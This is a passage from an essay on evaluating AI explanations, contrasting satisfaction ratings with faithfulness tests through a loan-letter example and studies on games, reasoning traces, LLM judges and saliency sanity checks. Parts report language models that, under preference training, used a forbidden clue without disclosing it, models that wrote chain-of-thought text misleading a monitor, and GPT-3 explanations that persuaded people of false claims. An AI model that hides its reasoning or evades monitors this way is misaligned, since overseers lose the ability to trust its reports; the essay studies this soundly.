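They asked 60 people to play the game and explain each move aloud. The game paused for ten seconds after every move while software transcribed the player's reason. They collected more than 2,000 moves with reasons and used them to train a neural network to turn a game position and a move into a sentence. For a move to the right, for example, the network generated a sentence saying that there were cars to the left and in front, so the frog had to go right to avoid them.

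Ehsan and colleagues write that such sentences do not necessarily reveal how an agent decides, and that people who need a more technical account may need other methods as well. They judged the sentences by ratings. In their first study, 128 people watched five moves, each with three reasons: one from the network, one the researchers had picked as the best human reason, and one drawn at random from the players' reasons. Participants rated whether each reason gave them confidence in the character, sounded human, justified the move and helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

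The network's reasons scored higher than the random ones on all four statements and lower than the best human ones. The random reasons were easy to beat because they could mention objects that weren't on the screen. The moves in the videos came from human players, so there was no agent whose computation a reason could describe. A high score for understanding the agent's behaviour therefore showed only that the reason suited the move. One participant described asking whether these were the reasons they would have given themselves, which tests plausibility.

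The second study is closer to the bank's choice. It used two versions of the network, one that received only the 7-by-7 grid of squares around the frog and one that received the whole board. When 65 people compared the two, 48 had more confidence in the agent with whole-board reasons and 15 in the other. People liked the signs of planning ahead in the whole-board reasons. The researchers had also found that a program could learn to play the game well from the small grid alone. If such a program had controlled the frog, the preferred reasons could have cited objects that the program had never received as input.

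*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) describes an earlier round of the project, in which 53 people watched three agents explain their actions in different styles. Satisfaction depended on qualities such as explanatory power, relatability and understandability, and an explanation can have all three without describing the agent's computation. This is fine for a game, especially when the researchers are clear about it. It would be a problem if a bank used the same method to write letters to applicants, and they took the letters as reports of how the model worked.

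### Training language models on preferences

Ehsan and colleagues compared two versions of one system. Developers of language models make similar comparisons many thousands of times in preference training, which adjusts a model towards responses that people prefer. Usually, a second model, called a reward model, learns from people's past choices and scores responses in their place. It receives the prompt and the response but no information about the computation that produced the response, so its score, like a satisfaction rating, can miss whether an explanation is faithful.

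Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested whether this makes explanations less faithful. The explanations were chains of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. The researchers used two tasks in which the prompt contained a tempting clue and told the model not to use it:

- In the algebra task, the model answered a multiple-choice problem. The prompt included a "math book" with the solution to that very problem, and an instruction not to use the solutions.
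- In the pronoun task, the model chose a male or female pronoun for a sentence about, say, a toolmaker. The instruction was not to rely on stereotypes about professions.

To test whether the model had used the clue anyway, the researchers removed it and ran the model again. They replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or replaced "toolmaker" with a neutral word such as "person". They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when the clue was present, but the explanation didn't mention the clue.

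With the instruction in the prompt, the larger of the two reward models gave lower scores to correct answers that disclosed using the solution than to correct answers that didn't mention it. Penalising a broken rule is sensible, but the reward model could detect the broken rule only if the response disclosed it. The language model could therefore get the highest scores by using the solution without mentioning it.

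Ferreira and colleagues first used the larger reward model to select responses, without any training. When it picked the best of 16 responses instead of taking a single one, accuracy on the algebra task rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the proportion of explanations that mentioned using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Some of the gain was legitimate, because the reward model was also good at recognising right answers. Accuracy rose even without the solution in the prompt, and the advantage from having it shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 percentage points. The pronoun task gives clearer evidence of harm. The effect of the clue on stereotypical answers grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while the proportion of explanations that mentioned using the clue rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

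They then trained the language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. For each prompt, they sampled ten responses and trained the model to write more like the highest-scoring one and less like the lowest-scoring one. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations. "Single" means the model's most likely response, and "majority" means the most common answer among 16 random samples. The rows with disclaimers show the researchers' remedy.

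| Training | Algebra, single | Algebra, majority | Pronouns, single | Pronouns, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| Smaller reward model | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| Smaller reward model, with disclaimers | 22.8 | 31.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Larger reward model | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Larger reward model, with disclaimers | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

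Ordinary preference training increased unfaithful explanations in six of the eight comparisons, although one increase was under a percentage point. With the smaller reward model, unfaithful explanations became less common on the pronoun task. Perhaps that reward model gave lower scores to stereotypical answers, so the language model would have produced fewer of them to explain misleadingly. These results support the claim that preference training can make explanations less faithful, but the size of the effect depends on what the reward model rewards.

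To address this, the researchers gave the reward model some information about the computation. When removing the clue changed the answer, they added a sentence to the response before scoring it, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." The reward model could then penalise use of the clue even if the explanation didn't mention it. In one version, they added the sentence whenever the answer changed, and in a second, only when the original answer was also the one the clue pointed to. The table shows the second version, which worked better on the algebra task.

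The disclaimers cut the highest rate on the pronoun task from 25.0% to 11.7%, but they helped much less with algebra, where both "majority" rates stayed above the level before training. The method also requires researchers to know in advance which clue to remove. That was easy in these two tasks, but a bank that had never suspected that its model used postcodes would not think to test for them. Ferreira and colleagues describe the need for good altered prompts as a core challenge and acknowledge that they tested only two controlled settings.

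In two studies, researchers used an automated monitor to check models' chains of thought during training, and the models began writing text that misled the monitor. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it keeps its automated graders from seeing the chain of thought during training.

### Arguments for false headlines

A developer could also select explanations by how strongly they persuade people. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested how people respond to persuasive text that is wrong. Their experiment had 589 participants and 11,780 observations. (The paper also gives larger totals, in which 11,780 is the number of ratings of news headlines alone.)

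Participants rated 20 statements from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), saw an AI's feedback on each one and could then change their rating. Some saw only a verdict, such as "This is false". Others also saw an explanation, which the language model GPT-3 had generated by completing "This is FALSE because…" or "This is TRUE because…". An explanation was honest if it argued for the right verdict and deceptive if it argued for the wrong one.

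Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings of headlines more than honest ones did, by an extra 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and it may exaggerate how persuasive the deceptive text was, because deceptive explanations had more room to change ratings if people's first ratings tended to be right. For example, someone who first rates a true headline at 4 can rise only one point after an honest explanation but can fall three after a deceptive one.

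The comparison with bare verdicts is fairer, because both kinds of feedback pushed people in the same direction. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72. The extra effect did not depend significantly on how much people said they trusted AI systems. Explanations whose conclusions didn't follow from their premises were less persuasive, so readers responded to the quality of the argument.

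This experiment measured belief, not satisfaction, and "deceptive" explanations were those that were wrong about the headline. None of the explanations, honest or deceptive, was a faithful account of GPT-3's own judgement, because the researchers chose the verdict before GPT-3 wrote the explanation. So the results don't show that people prefer unfaithful explanations. But they suggest that a developer who kept the explanations that changed people's minds the most could end up keeping false ones.

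### How people rate reasoning text

Some language models now write long chains of thought that developers can show to users. Two studies suggest that people prefer explanations written afterwards, so choosing by approval might favour those explanations over text that helped produce the answer.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate reasoning text for questions about which events happened at the same time. Each group of 25 saw one of four kinds of text: DeepSeek R1's original reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation that another model wrote after seeing R1's reasoning and answer, or a correct chain of steps that a program assembled from the relevant facts.

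| Statement (rated 1 to 5) | R1's original text | Summary | Explanation written afterwards | Program's correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| It was consistent with the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |

R1's own text scored lowest on every statement about quality, and the program's steps scored highest. The program's steps scored 4.86 for helping people understand why the model had reached its conclusion, although no model had written them while working out an answer. (The paper calls these scores medians, but they look like averages, since the median of 25 whole-number ratings would be a whole number.)

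Bhambri and colleagues group the last two statements in the table under "faithfulness". They mean faithfulness to the facts in the question, so text can score high and still give a completely false account of the model. The low scores for R1's text also don't have to mean that people like falsehood. R1 often writes at great length, and participants found its text far more mentally demanding than the other kinds, which could easily explain the scores.

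The researchers also trained four smaller language models on each kind of text. Three of the four answered most accurately after training on R1's text, while the program's steps were among the least useful. A developer who picked training text by its ratings would have picked one of the worst kinds for accuracy, though usefulness for training doesn't measure faithfulness either.

The second study measured how people used such text as well as how they rated it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants knew enough to follow an argument but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each of the five groups had 25 people. Each person saw eight of R1's answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correctly judging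 which were right.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| R1's reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of that text | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

(The percentages of wrong answers accepted follow from the precision and recall that the paper reports.)

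Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative. This seems too strong for reasoning text, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only about 2. It also led to as many correct judgements as the two-sided arguments did. People accepted wrong answers least often with two-sided arguments, as one would want, but the six-point difference could easily be chance in groups this small.

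The ratings are more relevant to choosing explanations. Participants rated R1's reasoning text and its summary least helpful for understanding how R1 had reached its answer. They rated the one-sided and two-sided arguments higher, though a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written these after R1 answered. A developer who chose by this rating would discard the text R1 produced before answering and keep text from a model with no access to R1's computation.

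The discarded text might not have given readers a true picture. In a study by Levy and colleagues, readers did little better than chance at identifying which sentence had influenced a later one. Their most popular choice was right on only 40% of questions, and no more often on the 25 questions where at least half of them agreed. A reward model learns from what raters have in common, so if their shared reading of such text is usually wrong, adding more raters won't correct it. How much the text misleads people also seems to depend on the model. Readers did worse than guessing on text from one model, Qwen-3 (21% correct), and better than guessing on text from the other, DeepSeek R1 (38%).

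Palod and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Sharma and others, in which people rated language model responses with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as those with faithful ones when they saw each response on its own. This is more evidence for the "unrelated" column of the bank's table.

### Language models as judges

Asking people is slow, so researchers have begun to use language models to rate explanations. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from five common methods, including SHAP and LIME. They told it to answer as a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user, and collected more than 17,000 sets of ratings.

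The judge received a description of the task and the data, the type of model, the name of the explanation method and the explanation itself. If the explanation was about a single case, it also received the prediction and some of the input values. For a breast cancer model, the judge might receive a prediction that a tumour was benign and a SHAP explanation that gave the highest scores to the tumour's average radius and texture, but it could not change the radius and run the model again to see whether the prediction changed.

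Faithfulness was one of the eight criteria, along with others such as clarity, actionability and trust calibration. The judge had to answer the question "How closely does the explanation reflect the real reasoning of the ML model?" Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale has no such question. Including it was less of an improvement than it appears, because the judge had no more means of answering it than a loan applicant has when she reads her letter.

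The choice of explanation method accounted for about 87% of the variation in GPT-5.4's faithfulness scores, compared with 11% for its clarity scores. Some methods may be more faithful than others. But the prompt named the method, so GPT-5.4 may have relied more on the method's reputation in its training data than on the explanation itself. Researchers could test this by swapping the method names on the same explanations.

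Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the faithfulness scores for SHAP and LIME with the results of a test that removes the top-ranked features. The correlation was −0.13 overall and practically zero for classification tasks. The scores did correlate (0.66 to 0.75) with stability, or how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The researchers note that this could be because SHAP was both more stable than LIME and rated more faithful. A stable explanation can also be consistently wrong, as the income letter would be if the bank sent it to every rejected applicant.

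The judge agreed better with people. Forty-eight participants rated explanations of a model that predicted whether a customer would leave a phone company. Across 32 average ratings (four explanations on eight criteria), the correlation between the participants and the judge was 0.69. This partly reflects agreement about the criteria themselves. For example, both might generally rate explanations higher on clarity than on actionability. The correlation was 0.80 for faithfulness alone and −0.89 for actionability, but with only four explanations to rank, a random ranking would reach at least 0.80 one time in six.

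Even perfect agreement with people would show only that the judge could reproduce their ratings, and it would miss whatever those ratings miss. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues sensibly say that the judge should complement human studies and technical tests, not replace them. They also suggest that a future system could generate further explanations for any criterion with a low score. If that criterion were faithfulness, the system would keep producing explanations until the judge rated one as faithful, even though the judge had never examined the model. The suggestion would make more sense if the judge also received results from tests on the model, much as Ferreira and colleagues used disclaimers to tell their reward models when a clue had changed the answer.

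## When are ratings the right evidence, and what should accompany them?

Ratings from people or from a language model are poor evidence of faithfulness. But a bank also needs to know whether applicants can understand its letters and will accept them, and asking applicants is the obvious way to find out.

### The case for questionnaires

Explanation satisfaction is a feeling, so testing the loan model can't show whether an applicant is satisfied. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) notes that researchers can measure some things directly, such as task performance, but need a set of questions for most others. One study in that review examined which explanation styles people preferred in stress-monitoring apps. Ratings are direct evidence when researchers want to know about preference, usability or acceptance.

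Ratings can also reveal a failure that a faithfulness test would miss. An accurate letter is no use to an applicant who stops reading after the first paragraph, and the bank could learn of this problem from low clarity ratings. But ratings only predict what people will do, so a bank that already sends letters could also count how many applicants correct an error or reapply.

Questionnaires are cheap, need no access to the model and work for any explanation format. Wardatzky, Inel and Bernstein point out in *Toward Operationalizing a Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems Explanations* that many faithfulness metrics suit only post-hoc feature scores, which makes it hard to compare different kinds of explanation. A questionnaire can compare a heatmap with a letter, provided researchers keep the wording the same. It is also better than no evaluation, which is a realistic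 alternative. According to a survey cited in the 2024 overview, 33% of XAI research relied on anecdotal evidence and only 22% tested explanations on people.

Ratings are more direct evidence when they come from a system's real users, but the overview found that researchers often recruit stand-ins through online panels. A panel member can say whether a rejection letter is clear, but she has not been refused a loan, so her willingness to accept the decision is weak evidence of whether a real applicant would accept it. The choice of question also matters. Wardatzky and colleagues warn that asking people how much an explanation improved their understanding may give a different result from questions that measure their understanding before and after they see it. Only the before-and-after questions can support a claim that people learned something.

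### Do expert raters do better?

Experts are probably better judges of whether an explanation suits their own work. A radiologist can tell whether a heatmap is precise enough to use and would notice a medical error that a layperson would miss. In Han and colleagues' study, doctors also responded more than students did to a faithfulness score, at least when the highlights looked right.

But knowing medicine or lending is different from knowing the model, and explanations that looked right swayed both these doctors and the experts in the bail study. Haufe and colleagues give another reason experts may reject true explanations. A hiring model could put weight on a protected attribute, such as sex, to remove its influence from the other features. A regulator who saw a high score for sex would reasonably suspect discrimination, even though the model was correcting for that influence.

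Experts in machine learning have similar trouble. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) write in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that visual appeal has often guided the design of heatmap methods. They found that some widely used methods drew much the same picture whatever the model had learned. An expert who can run the model can judge an explanation far better, but then her test results are the useful evidence, not her rating.

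### Why a faithfulness score can't simply replace ratings

Researchers who compute faithfulness instead of using a questionnaire have to choose a definition of it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* gives an example in which three common definitions each favour a different explanation of the same output.

The model in the example has four features and gives the input a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign importance to the features as follows:

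| Explanation | Importance of features 1, 2, 3, 4 | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Infidelity is the average squared difference between each importance score and the effect of removing that feature. Explanation A's scores match every effect, so its infidelity is zero. The other two columns use only the two features that each explanation ranks highest. Keeping just features 1 and 2, A's top pair, lowers the model's score from 20 to 1, because those features contribute little without feature 3 or 4. Keeping B's top pair preserves the most of the model's score, and removing C's top pair lowers it the most.

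The paper constructed this example to prove that the definitions can conflict, so it doesn't show how often they do. According to the paper, they conflict because they test different claims. A list of important features could mean that the scores predict what happens when each feature changes, that the top features are enough to produce the output, or that the output depends on them. Researchers should therefore decide how readers will understand the explanation, then choose the matching test, all before seeing any results. Haufe and colleagues report that developers can make their own method look especially faithful by picking a favourable metric.

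Even an undisputed gain in faithfulness may not help everyone, since many people in Baer and colleagues' study predicted poorly with fully correct heatmaps.

### Starting from the purpose

One response is to value an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision, as Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) do in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. A perfect reasoner who had the whole application would gain nothing from an explanation derived from that application and the model's output. Explanations can help with such decisions only because people don't use all the information they have.

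We can apply the three quantities the paper defines to the earlier bank case, in which everyone earning under £25,000 would default and everyone else would repay. We assume that officers who aren't given an explanation always follow the postcode model.

| Quantity | What it compares | Value in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | The best use of the applications, and the best policy without seeing them | 1.00 − 0.78 = 0.22 |
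| Human-complementary value | The best use of the applications, and the best use of the officers' own decisions | 1.00 − 0.94 = 0.06 |
| Behavioural value | The officers' results with an explanation and without it | Up to 0.06 |

The bank could calculate the first quantity before testing anyone. If it were close to zero, no explanation could do much for an officer who already made the best decisions possible without reading the applications. Calculating the second requires only a pilot without explanations. In a task where people judged whether product reviews were positive, Guo and colleagues found that the explanations added almost nothing to what people's own decisions already reflected. No explanation improved accuracy by more than about one percentage point, as a pilot would have indicated.

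One objection to the third quantity is that it can favour a false explanation. In this example, the income letter could be worth the full 0.06 while the postcode letter is worth nothing.

Researchers can partly meet this objection by applying the framework to a different decision, one that depends on a fact about the model itself. In one of the paper's demonstrations, the question was whether a model had been trained on toxic comments, though a language model stood in for the human judges. An auditor deciding whether the loan model uses postcodes would likewise benefit from the postcode letter and be misled by the income letter. Researchers still need a definite right answer and a value for each outcome. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the values may be unknown and suggest checking a whole class of possible values.

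Haufe and colleagues also start from the explanation's purpose. They propose finding out what users need to know, turning that into a formal problem, and only then designing an explanation method and testing it on data with known answers. They concede that nobody can formally prove that the problem matches what users wanted.

The purposes of an explanation can also conflict within a single rejection letter. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons, partly to discourage discrimination and partly to help applicants improve or correct their records. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* gives an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points of risk, but neither adds any alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A method based on Shapley values, which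 also underlie SHAP, assigns 2 points each to the short history and the heavy credit use, so a letter with room for two reasons names missed payments and enquiries instead. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would remove all 4 points. If the entry about existing credit were a clerical error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

The split is reasonable if the letter is meant to divide responsibility for the score, but unhelpful if it is meant to show the applicant what to fix. We can rule out some tests once we know the letter's purpose, but someone still has to decide which purpose takes priority.

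### Explaining a model that has learned nothing

One useful first check works even when nobody knows the right explanation. Adebayo and colleagues generated heatmaps for a trained image classifier, then replaced its learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. They generated the heatmaps again after each step until the whole network was random. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't be showing much about what the model learned.

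Plain gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed this check, as did a method called GradCAM. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values while working backwards through the network, failed because its heatmaps stayed almost the same throughout. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a classifier.

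A second check compared the trained model with one trained on shuffled labels, which could only memorise its training pictures. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit for the shuffled-label model, as a sensible explanation might. Someone judging these heatmaps by eye could easily have accepted them.

Later work found problems with the first check. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise does very well on it. A common measure of the similarity between heatmaps $A$ and $B$ includes the factor

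$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of about zero, which makes the factor tiny and the heatmaps count as very different. A method can therefore score well by being noisy.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should sometimes stay similar when later layers are randomized. If the untouched earlier layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the output can't depend on the lake before or after randomization. When they tested faithfulness directly by blurring parts of the picture, Guided Backprop did better than plain gradients. The argument about untouched layers is weaker once every layer is random, and Adebayo and colleagues saw little change in Guided Backprop even then.

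The choice of task also matters. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that a picture of a digit contains only the digit, so even an untrained network may highlight the right place. In one of the tasks they built to avoid this, the network saw two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the answer. Guided Backprop highlighted only the relevant picture for the trained network, but both for the untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation should depend on the model, but suspect that passing the check is too easy to be informative.

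In the loan example, an explainer that wrote "income too low" on every rejection letter would fail the randomisation check, because its letters would stay the same for a random model. But a program that searched for the best readable rule without seeing postcodes would pass, because it would usually find a different rule for a random model. It would still return the false income rule for the real model. Failing the check can therefore justify suspicion of a method, but passing it doesn't establish faithfulness. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) goes too far when it takes low similarity after randomisation as a sign that its heatmaps show what the model sees.

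### A combined design

A study that wanted to say something about both the model and its users could proceed in this order:

1. **Check faithfulness without users.** State what the explanation claims, choose tests of that claim in advance, and include the randomised-model check. Discard explanations that fail badly.
2. **Divide participants into four groups.** One sees no explanation, one a placebic explanation, one an explanation of a randomised model, and one the real explanation. Everyone sees the real model's outputs.
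3. **Test predictions on changed inputs**, with a baseline and with cases where the likely false explanations would give the wrong answer.
4. **Measure reliance**, including enough cases in which the system is wrong.
5. **Collect ratings last**, and report them as ratings.

The placebic group controls for receiving any reason at all, while the randomised-model group controls for presentation, because its explanations have the same format and polish as the real ones. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of Lai and Tan's fake-review experiment illustrates why this second control matters. Real heatmaps raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but randomly highlighted words raised it by 7. The confidence intervals overlap, so the 3-point difference is uncertain.

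Explanations of a randomised model may look strange, and people would then rate them lower for that reason alone, as they did with boxes around patches of grass. Researchers could first ask a separate group how sensible each explanation looks, then compare real and random explanations with similar scores. This would come close to comparing true and false explanations that look equally plausible, which earlier studies did not do.

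For the fourth step, researchers usually have to include more errors than the system normally makes. The loan model is wrong on 6% of applications, so an officer who reviewed 20 of them would meet only one or two mistakes. The results then need adjusting to the real error rate. Suppose an explanation makes officers accept correct advice 4 percentage points more often and wrong advice 10 points more often. If half the test cases are errors, accuracy falls by 3 points. At the model's normal error rate, it rises by about 3. A study should report both ratios from the previous section and the adjusted result.

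Reporting ratings as ratings means writing "applicants found the letter clear", and leaving "applicants understood the model" to the prediction test.

### Order, sample size and cost

Taking a test can change how people rate an explanation, so ratings collected after the test aren't comparable with ratings collected after a first reading. If first impressions matter, as they do for a letter that people read once, a separate group should rate the explanation right after reading it.

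The prediction and reliance tests can also affect each other, because someone who has practised predicting a model may use its advice differently. The safest solution is to use different people for each test.

These comparisons require many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, a study needs about 175 people in each. Four groups require 700 people, or 1,400 if the two tests use separate samples. At half an hour per person, testing one explanation method with separate samples would take 700 hours of participants' time. To support a claim that two explanations are equally satisfying, a study must rule out a difference of that size, which takes about 190 people per group.

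Few research teams could do this for every method and format, and Wardatzky and colleagues say that testing every format on users isn't feasible. Running the faithfulness tests first helps, because they can eliminate some methods before anyone recruits a participant. A small pilot can also show whether the task leaves room for improvement. A team that can run only one user test should probably choose the one that most directly tests its main claim and drop the other claims. I would keep the placebic group even in a small study, because a good result is hard to interpret without it.

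### What each measure can support

| Measure | What it responds to | What it misses | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness tests | Changes in the model's output when researchers alter its inputs, or in the explanation when they alter the model | Whether anyone can understand or use the explanation | The explanation is accurate about the model, in the sense that the test defines |
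| Prediction tests | What people infer about the model from the explanation | False reasons that happen to fit the test cases; whether people use what they learned | People can predict the model better on cases like these |
| Reliance measures | Whether people follow right advice and override wrong advice | Whether the stated reason was the model's reason | People make better decisions on this task |
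| Ratings | How clear, sensible and pleasant the explanation seems, and often how well the task went | Whether the explanation is true; how much people learned | People found the explanation satisfying |

Suppose a bank tests two explainers on a complicated loan model. The first prints a table of eleven factors with their points, and the second writes a friendly two-sentence letter. All the results below are invented.

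| Result | Placebic letter | Table of factors | Friendly letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the main stated reason reverses the decision | n/a | 90% | 30% |
| Correct predictions on changed applications | 55% | 70% | 45% |
| Wrong recommendations that officers override | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Average satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Satisfaction when the explainer describes a randomised model | n/a | 2.6 | 4.2 |

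A bank that used only the questionnaire would choose the friendly letter. That letter gives the wrong main reason most of the time, and it leaves people worse at predicting what the model will do than an empty sentence does. In the last row, people rated the letter almost as highly when it described a model that had learned nothing, so its high rating came mostly from the writing.

The bank could defend sending the table of factors but not the letter with no content. Applicants liked the table less, though, and that rating is still informative. The bank should find out whether they objected to the format or to the reasons, for instance by using the same format to explain a model whose reasons few people would mind. If satisfaction rose sharply, the bank should examine its loan model before rewriting the explanation.

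If the format was the problem, the bank could put the main reason from the table into two friendly sentences. It would then have to repeat the faithfulness tests, because shortening an explanation can change its meaning. If several versions gave the same reason equally accurately, the bank could reasonably use applicants' ratings to choose between them.
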